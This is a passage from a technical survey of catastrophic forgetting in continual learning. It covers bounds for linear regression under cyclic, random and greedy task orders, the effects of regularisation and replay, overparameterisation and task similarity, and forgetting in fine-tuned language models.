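where the $\theta_i$ are the nonzero principal angles, and some labels reach this bound if all the nonzero singular values of the first task are 1. In the worst case, the first task brings the parameters no closer to $w^*$. Each of the other $k-1$ steps then multiplies the distance by $\cos\theta$. The model ends with an exact fit of the second task and misses the first by $\sin\theta$ times the remaining distance. The ½ comes from averaging over the two tasks.

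| Angle | Forgetting after 1 cycle ($k=2$) | After 10 cycles ($k=20$) | After 100 cycles ($k=200$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 0.0024 | 0.0022 | 0.0009 |
| 13° | 0.024 | 0.0094 | below 0.000001 |
| 45° | 0.125 | below 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| 86° | 0.0024 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Forgetting is largest when $\cos^2\theta=(k-1)/k$. After one cycle, the worst angle is 45°, with forgetting of 0.125. After ten cycles, it is about 13°, with forgetting of 0.0094. For large $k$, the maximum forgetting is about $1/(2e(k-1))$.

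This explains two conflicting claims about task similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues observed in 2020 that neural networks forget little when tasks are either very similar or very different, as in the table's first column. Doan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that similar tasks carry a greater risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in Doan's analysis, but also find that similar tasks become the worst case after the learner has repeated them many times.

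The formula also shows why forgetting has a better guarantee than the distance to the joint solution. At an angle of 1°, the squared distance to $w^*$ can still be 99% of its starting value after ten cycles. Forgetting is at most 0.00015, because parameters that fit one of two nearly parallel tasks almost fit the other. A bound on forgetting can hold for all tasks, while a bound on the distance has to depend on the angle and becomes useless as the angle shrinks.

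### Cycles of three or more tasks

When $T\ge3$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle and $k$ is a multiple of $T$ greater than $T^2$, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting satisfies

$$\frac{T^2}{24e\,k}\;\le\;\text{worst case}\;\le\;\min\Big\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt k},\;\frac{T^2(d-r_{\max})}{2k}\Big\},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. Both upper bounds tend to zero, so a cyclic order is never catastrophic.

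The proof compares forgetting with the drop $\Delta$ in squared distance over one more cycle. The distance from the current parameters to the exact fits of task $m$ is at most the length of the path through the next $m$ projections. The square of a sum of $m$ lengths is at most $m$ times the sum of their squares, so the squared error on task $m$ is at most $m\Delta$. The drops over $k/T$ cycles add up to at most 1, so their average is at most $T/k$. If the latest drop were never larger than the average, forgetting would be at most about $T^2/(2k)$. Evron and colleagues could prove this order of magnitude only for special cases, such as running through the tasks forwards and then backwards.

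The general guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of repetitions. Forgetting can never exceed 1, but with ten tasks, $T^2/\sqrt k$ falls below 1 only after 1,000 complete cycles. In 2023 Kong, Swartworth and colleagues proved a bound of order $T^3/k$, which does not depend on the dimension and shrinks much faster as the tasks are repeated.

For tasks with one example each, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, obtained a bound that depends on the data. For $T$ tasks, the 2022 bound contains a factor of $T^2/2$ regardless of the inputs. The new bound replaces this factor with one that depends on the order of the tasks and is at most the sum, over all pairs of tasks, of the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs. For 100 tasks whose inputs all have pairwise cosines of 0.05, the factor drops from 5,000 to at most about 12. If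 the inputs are all perpendicular, the factor is zero and one cycle solves every task.

### Random orders

If the learner instead picks a random task at every step, possibly one it has seen before, the expected forgetting is at most

$$\frac{9\,(d-r_{\text{avg}})}{k},$$

where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent inputs per task. The number of tasks does not appear. Evron and colleagues compared the two orders on 128 one-example tasks in two dimensions, chosen to make the cycle slow, and the random order forgot less.

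The advantage of random order is that it protects against an unlucky arrangement of tasks, but it is not always better than a cycle. With 100 perpendicular one-example tasks, a learner that cycles through them solves them all in 100 steps, while one that picks tasks at random needs about 520 steps on average to see each task once. Yu and Diakonikolas argue that weak correlation between equations explains why the cyclic Kaczmarz method is often faster in applications such as medical imaging.

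Choosing the task order can also help. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, studied greedy orders, which make consecutive tasks as dissimilar as possible. Dissimilar tasks produce longer projections, which bring the parameters closer to $w^*$, the reverse of the construction that makes forgetting almost total. In their experiments on random data and on linear classification of CIFAR-100 images, average error fell faster in greedy orders than in random ones. However, they proved that a greedy order can fail catastrophically if it uses each task only once. If it may repeat tasks, the average error falls at least as fast as $k^{-1/3}$.

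The 2022 bound for random orders grows with the number of parameters, so it is not very informative for very large models. Evron and colleagues suspected that this dependence was unnecessary. In *From continual learning to SGD and back*, which circulated in 2025, Evron and a partly different group removed it. They showed that training on a whole task has the same effect as one step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance from the parameters to the task's exact fits. A step of size 1 lands on the nearest fit. They then used the theory of stochastic gradient descent to obtain a bound of order $k^{-1/4}$ for any dimension. They also replaced the factor $d-r_{\text{avg}}$ with its square root, and proved a bound of order $\sqrt{T r_{\text{avg}}}/k$.

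The rate $k^{-1/4}$ is very slow because a guarantee for the final model has to show that the last error is not much larger than the average over all steps. When tasks arrive at random, the expected error on the next task just before training on it equals the expected error on a random task from the whole collection. These errors add up to at most 1, so over $k$ steps they average at most $1/k$. Averaging the parameters from all steps would avoid the difficulty, and Evron and colleagues already had a bound of order $1/k$ for that average in 2022, but practitioners normally keep the last model.

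### Regularisation between tasks

Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, got around the difficulty by changing the training. At each step their learner minimises

$$\tfrac12\|X_{\tau(t)}w-y_{\tau(t)}\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2.$$

This penalty applies to changes from the previous parameters, whereas ridge regression penalises large parameters. The learner therefore no longer fits each task exactly. For a task with one example whose input has length $R$, the learner moves a fraction $R^2/(R^2+\lambda_t)$ of the way to the nearest exact fit, where $\lambda_t$ is the penalty strength.

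With a fixed penalty of $\lambda=R^2(\ln k-1)$, where $R$ is now the largest singular value of any task, half the average squared error over all tasks is at most $5R^2\|w^*\|^2\ln k/k$. For $k=1{,}000$ steps and a single example of length $R$, the learner moves only about 14% of the way to an exact fit at each step. Training on each task for a limited number of gradient steps instead gives the same guarantee. With a step size of $0.01/R^2$ and 1,000 tasks, this means about 16 gradient steps per task. Both methods require the learner to know the number of tasks in advance.

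A penalty that increases from task to task removes the logarithm and gives a bound of order $1/k$. No method can improve on this order in the worst case, because the learner may not have seen every task after $k$ random draws. Suppose there are $k$ tasks with perpendicular inputs of length 1, and each label is set to $1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$ by coin toss. After $k$ draws, about 37% of the tasks are still unseen, and the learner can only guess their labels. The average squared error is about $0.37/k$, even if the learner has forgotten nothing.

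Levinstein and colleagues concluded that increasing the penalty or shortening the training over successive tasks helps, at least in the worst case. At the time, the best comparable guarantee for unregularised training was far weaker, but it was unclear whether unregularised training was worse or only harder to analyse.

### The optimal rate without regularisation

For random orders, Attia and colleagues improved the rate for plain training to $k^{-1/2}$ in 2025. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong reached $k^{-3/4}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, and in June they proved the optimal rate of $1/k$ in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*.

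The proof compares $k$ random tasks with $k+1$. Deleting any one of $k+1$ random tasks leaves a sequence with the same distribution as $k$ random tasks. The expected drop in squared distance from step $k$ to step $k+1$ is therefore the average effect of deleting one task, over all $k+1$ choices. The changes in squared distance from these deletions sum to at most $3\|w^*\|^2$, whatever the tasks are, so the expected drop is at most $3\|w^*\|^2/(k+1)$. If every task multiplied the squared distance by a number $y$ between 0 and 1, the drop would be $y^k(1-y)$, which has the same form as the two-task formula.

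Two AI models found the proof. Gemini Deep Think related the problem to an inequality from functional analysis, but supported this with a theorem that is not in the paper it cited. Dereziński and Dong gave the idea to ChatGPT Pro, which proved the inequality. They then checked and rewrote the argument.

Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, gave a simpler proof in October and stated the result for forgetting itself. Measured as half the squared error, the expected forgetting after $k$ random tasks is at most

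$$\frac{10\,R^2\|w^*\|^2}{k}.$$

The last column of the table ignores the constants in the bounds, so it compares only the rates.

| Date | Training on each task | Order of the bound | Tasks needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | exact fit | $(d-r_{\text{avg}})/k$ | $100\,(d-r_{\text{avg}})$ |
| 2025 | exact fit | $k^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| 2025 | exact fit | $k^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| 2025 | fixed penalty | $(\ln k)/k$ | about 650 |
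| 2025 | increasing penalty | $1/k$ | 100 |
| April 2026 | exact fit | $k^{-3/4}$ | about 460 |
| June 2026 | exact fit | $1/k$ | 100 |

For random task orders, regularisation seemed to have an advantage only because of the proofs available in 2025. Plain training has the same worst-case rate, so this theory no longer justifies increasing the penalty over time. These are all upper bounds, though, and a penalty may still help on particular tasks.

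Cyclic orders differ in that regularisation improves the worst case when the cycle is long enough. Levinstein and colleagues list an upper bound by Cai and Diakonikolas of order $T\sqrt{\log(k/T)}/k$ for cyclic training with a fixed penalty. Without the penalty, the worst case is at least of order $T^2/k$.

### Classification and deep networks

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023), by Evron and several of the same colleagues, extended the projection view from linear regression to linear classifiers. Logistic loss has no finite minimum on separable data, so the learner adds a vanishingly small penalty on changes from the previous parameters. Apart from an overall scale, training on a task then moves the parameters to the nearest point in the set of parameters that put every example of the task on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1.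 This set is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Repeated projections onto convex sets that share a point converge to a shared point in both cyclic and random orders, so neither order leads to catastrophic forgetting.

Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, dropped the assumption that the model is linear. In a homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every weight by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Training with a vanishing penalty still amounts to projecting the weights onto each task's set of solutions, but these sets are generally not convex. Several points in a set can then be equally near the current weights, and a projection can move the weights farther from a solution to all the tasks.

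They give an example with only two tasks and four parameters. The model outputs $ax_1+bx_2$, with $a=u_1^2-v_1^2$ and $b=u_2^2-v_2^2$. Each task has one example with label +1, and the inputs are close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1). Fitting both with a margin of 1 requires $a$ to be about 9. But starting from zero, the nearest way to fit the first task is to set $b$ to about 1, which needs a single parameter of size 1, whereas raising $a$ to 9 would need one of size 3. Training on the second task then changes $b$ to about −1, and returning to the first changes it back. The parameters $u_1$ and $v_1$ stay at zero, so the model always fails one of the tasks. A linear model with $a$ and $b$ as its parameters would converge to a solution that fits both if the same two tasks alternated.

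The failure does not depend on finely tuned data or a special task order, and Schliserman and colleagues can construct similar cases for random starting weights of limited size. However, they prove convergence when training starts close enough to a joint solution and the output varies smoothly with the weights. Forgetting then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in both cyclic and random task orders. They suggest this may describe the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often start with low error on new tasks. But the required closeness depends on the joint solution, which is unknown beforehand, and ordinary ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition.

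### Contradictory tasks and noisy labels

All the convergence guarantees, for both linear models and deep networks, assume that one setting of the parameters solves every task, so they don't cover tasks that contradict each other. If one task requires $x_1+x_2=2$ and another requires $x_1+x_2=0$, training alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever. The squared error on the task just left is always 4, and no order or number of repetitions can reduce it. The same conflict arises when data change over time so that the right answer to the same input changes. In that case, forgetting the old answer may be desirable.

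A joint solution can exist even when the labels are noisy. If all the tasks together have fewer examples than the model has parameters, and the inputs are linearly independent, some parameter vector fits every noisy label. The guarantees then hold, but the bounds are proportional to $\|w^*\|^2$, and $w^*$ has to fit the noise as well. In the earlier isotropic example with noise variance 0.25, reducing the number of parameters per example from 2 to 1.1 makes the squared norm, and therefore the bound, more than four times as large. With more examples than parameters, noisy labels almost always leave no joint solution.

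Low forgetting also does not imply low test error, because $F(k)$ measures error on the examples the model has trained on. A model that has memorised every wrong label in every task has zero forgetting. Levinstein and colleagues note that almost all existing theories of sequential training with noisy labels restrict the inputs, for instance to independent features. Such restrictions exclude the adversarial collections of tasks behind the worst-case results.

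The 2022 theory also leaves out replay, a common remedy in which the learner stores some earlier examples and trains on them again alongside the new task. According to *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), Mahdaviyeh and colleagues showed in 2025 that replay can increase forgetting in overparameterised linear models.

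## Whether larger models forget less, from 2022

Double descent and forgetting both depend on which solution a training method reaches when many fit the data exactly. Gradient descent on a linear model converges to the one nearest its starting point, which is why Evron and colleagues could treat training on a sequence of tasks as a series of projections. In double descent, the starting point is usually zero, and extra parameters help by spreading the noise in one dataset over more directions. In forgetting, the starting point is the solution to an earlier task, and the harm comes from the change of task, even if the labels contain no noise. Extra parameters therefore help mainly when they keep training on the new task from changing the model along directions that the old task relies on.

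### Shuffled pixels and rotated inputs

Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, trained networks on ten versions of the MNIST digits, one after another. Each version shuffled the pixels of every picture in its own fixed random order. The networks had two hidden layers of 400 to 3,600 units each. Under plain SGD, average accuracy on the tasks seen so far dropped significantly, but much less in wide networks. They estimate that widening the networks can make up for most of the drop.

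They also tested two methods designed to prevent forgetting, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence. Both estimate how much each weight matters for earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. Widening alone produced much of the gain that these methods did. That comparison is slightly uneven because only the SGD networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training, but this does not affect the comparison between widths.

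To explain the effect, Goldfarb and Hand analysed two regression tasks in which a few hidden variables drive both features and labels. Each label is an exact linear function of $d$ hidden variables, $y=z^\top\theta$. The learner sees $p$ noisy mixtures of them, $x=Wz+u$, where each entry of $u$ has variance 1. The second task keeps the $n$ labels and applies one random rotation to all the inputs. Let $R_A$ be the test error on the first task after training on it, and $R_{BA}$ the test error on the same task after training on both. With probability at least $1-10e^{-cd}$ for some constant $c$,

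$$R_{BA}-R_A\;\le\;\Big(66\sqrt{\frac np}+\frac{12}{p\gamma}\Big)\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the strength of the signal in the features, and $\|\theta\|^2$ is the error from predicting zero everywhere. The theorem requires $n\ge d$, $p\ge17n$ and $p\ge1/\gamma$, and the columns of $W$ must be perpendicular and have equal length.

The $n$ inputs of the second task span a random subspace, which on average contains only a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of the first solution. With 100 parameters per example, training on the second task overwrites about 1% of that squared length. The new component it adds is almost orthogonal to the directions that matter for the first task.

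The constants in the bound are very loose. The bound falls below the error from predicting zero only with more than 4,356 parameters per example, but in simulations with 100 examples, forgetting already shrank as $p$ grew to 2,000.

Low forgetting is also worth little if the model never learned the first task. With isotropic features, the minimum-norm solution approaches zero as $p$ grows, and a model that predicts almost zero has almost nothing to forget. Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, ruled this out for the hidden-variable model by bounding the two errors themselves:

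$$R_A\le\Big(72\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{18n}{p}\Big)\|\theta\|^2,\qquad R_{BA}\le\Big(72\sqrt{\frac dn}+96\sqrt{\frac np}\Big)\|\theta\|^2.$$

These bounds require $p\ge20n$ and $\gamma\ge1/\sqrt{nd}$. Both bounds are small when there are far more examples than hidden variables and far more parameters than examples. A single overparameterised regression also does well under these conditions. Goldfarb and Hand say the first bound demonstrates a double descent effect, since it falls as $p$ grows. But it applies only from 20 parameters per example, far past the interpolation threshold, so it covers part of the second descent and not the peak. It is also uninformative with fewer than about 5,200 examples per hidden variable.

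### Task similarity and model size together

A complete random rotation favours a large model because, in high dimensions, it makes the two tasks almost perpendicular. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024) studied partial rotations in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their first task can have any inputs, as long as some linear model fits the labels exactly. The second task rotates those inputs within a random $m$-dimensional subspace and leaves their components outside it unchanged. They measure dissimilarity by $\alpha=m/p$, which is close to 0 for nearly identical tasks and 1 for a complete rotation. They measure overparameterisation by $1-r/p$, where $r$ is the number of linearly independent inputs.

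They derived the exact forgetting for the worst possible inputs, averaged over rotations. The values below come from their formula for large $p$. A value of 1 means that forgetting equals the untrained model's error on those inputs.

| Independent inputs per parameter, $r/p$ | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (interpolation threshold) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
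| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

At the threshold, forgetting is $2\alpha$, so it is greatest when the tasks are least similar. Only one solution fits the second task exactly there, and it keeps only the part of the first solution that the two tasks have in common. After a complete rotation, the final parameters are a random vector with the same length as the correct one. On average, the squared distance between the two vectors is twice their squared length, so the model does worse on the first task than if it had never trained.

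In a very large model, forgetting is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$, which is highest for tasks of intermediate similarity. A single input of length 1 with label 1 shows why. The rotated part of the input is nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the cosine between the old and new inputs is about $1-\alpha$. The trained model therefore outputs $1-\alpha$ on the new input, an error of $\alpha$. To correct this error, gradient descent adds $\alpha$ times the new input to the parameters, which shifts the output on the old input by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Forgetting is the square of this shift, which is 1/16 at $\alpha=0.5$, and adding more parameters cannot reduce it.

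Some of the improvement down the table arises simply because larger models can fit both tasks. Two tasks related by a complete rotation generally have a joint solution only if $p$ is at least $2r$, so in smaller models no method could fit both.

The first row seems to conflict with the 2022 result that an angle of 45° is worst for two tasks seen once. That result covers any fixed pair of tasks, but the tasks here are random. Two random directions in a plane are typically about 45° apart, so in a small model a complete rotation tends to produce the worst angle. In a model with thousands of parameters, it produces an angle close to 90°.

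Goldfarb and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks by shuffling only a central square of each digit or letter. With 400 hidden units per layer, forgetting was greatest when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. With 20 units for digits and 40 for letters, this peak was less pronounced, and fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones. This change is in the direction the theory predicts, but the narrow networks could still fit their training data, so the experiment did not reach the strictly rising pattern predicted at the threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues also caution that network width is not the same as $1-r/p$, and that critics regard shuffled-pixel tasks as a best case for real problems.

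### How much extra width buys

Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, measured how far a network's outputs on an old task drift while it learns new ones. They bound this drift by a quantity proportional to

$$t\,W^{-b},$$

where $t$ is the number of later tasks, $W$ is the width and $b$ depends on the data. The bound also grows with depth. They estimated $b$ from how far the weights moved during training, and got 0.31 for rotated digits and 0.12 for rotated pictures of clothing. With the first value, halving the bound takes a network about nine times as wide. With the second, it takes one about 320 times as wide.

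Some earlier experiments stopped at 2,048 units per layer and found no clear levelling off, but Guha and Lakshman found it when they went up to 65,536. Their proof assumes that weights move less during training in wider networks, which many experiments support but they do not derive. Each task has its own input and output layers, which are restored when that task is tested, so their results concern forgetting only in the layers between.

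### Label noise over a long sequence

None of these theorems adds noise to the labels. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) does, for linear models that fit each task exactly before moving on. Suppose $T$ tasks share the same true parameters $\beta$, and each brings $n$ new examples with isotropic features. The expected excess error after the last task is then

$$\Big(1-\frac np\Big)^T\|\beta\|^2+\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{p-n-1}\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac np\Big)^T\Big].$$

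For one task, this is the double-descent formula of 2019, and the interpolation peak stays at $p=n$ for any number of tasks. But with ten parameters per example, noise adds $0.11\sigma^2$ after one task and $1.11\sigma^2$ after many. In a larger model, each task contributes less noise, but later tasks also overwrite less of the noise left by earlier ones. In a long sequence, noise therefore adds at least $\sigma^2$ however large the model is.

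A penalty on changes from the previous parameters removes this floor. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* that the best fixed penalty for $T$ tasks grows in proportion to $T/\ln T$. The rough reason is that if each task moves the parameters a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its own fit, about $e^{-2\eta T}$ of the initial squared error remains after $T$ tasks, while the error from noise settles at a level proportional to $\eta$. The total error is lowest when $\eta$ is about $\ln T/(2T)$, and a stronger penalty makes $\eta$ smaller.

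Worst-case theory no longer justifies regularisation when one solution fits every task and the tasks arrive in random order, but a penalty improves the result itself when labels are noisy. The right penalty strength depends on the number of tasks. Karpel and colleagues prove that if the true parameters vary randomly from task to task, the average error under any fixed penalty eventually rises as tasks are added.

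Taking smaller gradient steps works nearly as well and takes less computation. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, found that for $T$ tasks with $N$ steps each, the best step size is proportional to $\ln T/(NT)$. Someone who has tuned the step size on 10 tasks could therefore multiply it by 0.03 for a sequence of 1,000. They also prove that an equal penalty on every parameter fails in one case, when there are fewer examples than parameters and only a few parameters need to change.

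### Replay moves the interpolation threshold

If a linear model replays $s$ stored examples of earlier tasks while fitting $n$ new ones, its interpolation threshold moves to $p=n+s$. In *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026), a model with 3,000 parameters learns eight tasks of 1,000 examples each, with $\sigma=0.02$. If the tasks share one true parameter vector of length 1, the paper's formula gives an error on the newest task of about 0.0014 with 1,000 stored examples and 0.012 with 1,900. More replay can therefore raise test error, as more training data can, by moving the threshold closer to the model's parameter count.

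The formula probably overstates the benefit of a small store. It multiplies the remaining error by $(p-n-s)/p$ at every task, which would be right if the $s$ stored examples were new each time. A model that has already fitted them learns less from seeing them again. This overstatement does not affect the location of the peak.

He and colleagues also trained deep networks on 20 tasks made from small photographs. Enlarging the replay store from nothing to 50% raised the error on the last task from 1.01 to 1.27. This shows that replay made the network learn the last task less well, but it does not show an increase in forgetting.

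A peak can occur even without label noise if the tasks' true parameters differ. Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024), in *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, solved the case of a linear model that fits several tasks at once. For two tasks with 100 examples each, whose true parameters are a squared distance $D$ apart, the difference adds about $0.11D$ to the average error with 1,000 parameters and $5.8D$ with 210. One set of parameters must fit labels from two different rules, and near the threshold an exact fit amplifies the mismatch just as it amplifies noise. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found similar error curves in deep networks.

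### Fine-tuned language models

*Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) remarks that recent theory on forgetting has focused mainly on linear regression. Unlike the models in that theory, most language models are not overparameterised relative to their pretraining text. If larger language models forget less, it is probably not because they have more ways to fit the data exactly.

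Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the model's test error before fine-tuning keeps falling. They fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

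The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 2,500 for the smaller model. It is therefore unclear whether greater size prevents the decline or only delays it.

The OLMo versions came from a single training run, so they also differed in their learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more its predictions worsened when they added random noise of a fixed size to its weights or fine-tuned it at a fixed learning rate. Beyond some amount of pretraining, this extra damage outweighed the improvement from further pretraining. Smaller changes to the weights postponed this point but could also limit what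 the model learned from fine-tuning.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting partly to a lack of spare capacity. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

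Limited capacity cannot explain all of Springer's results, because adding random noise to the weights gives a model nothing new to store. Sensitivity to weight changes does not fully explain Marek's results, because under a strong penalty the small or heavily trained models kept more of their earlier knowledge but failed to reach the target loss on the new text, as one would expect if they had run out of capacity. Both mechanisms may operate in the same model.

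Marek and colleagues also found that, among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so these models differed in length of pretraining as well as size.

Replay made a much bigger difference than size in their experiments, and it did not require the original data. They had the language model generate text resembling what it was trained on, then penalised changes in its predictions for that text, which prevented most forgetting. This worked for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion parameters, when they fine-tuned it to write code in the hardware language Verilog. But when they instead replayed another model's pretraining text, training Llama to predict the next token, it forgot more than with no replay.
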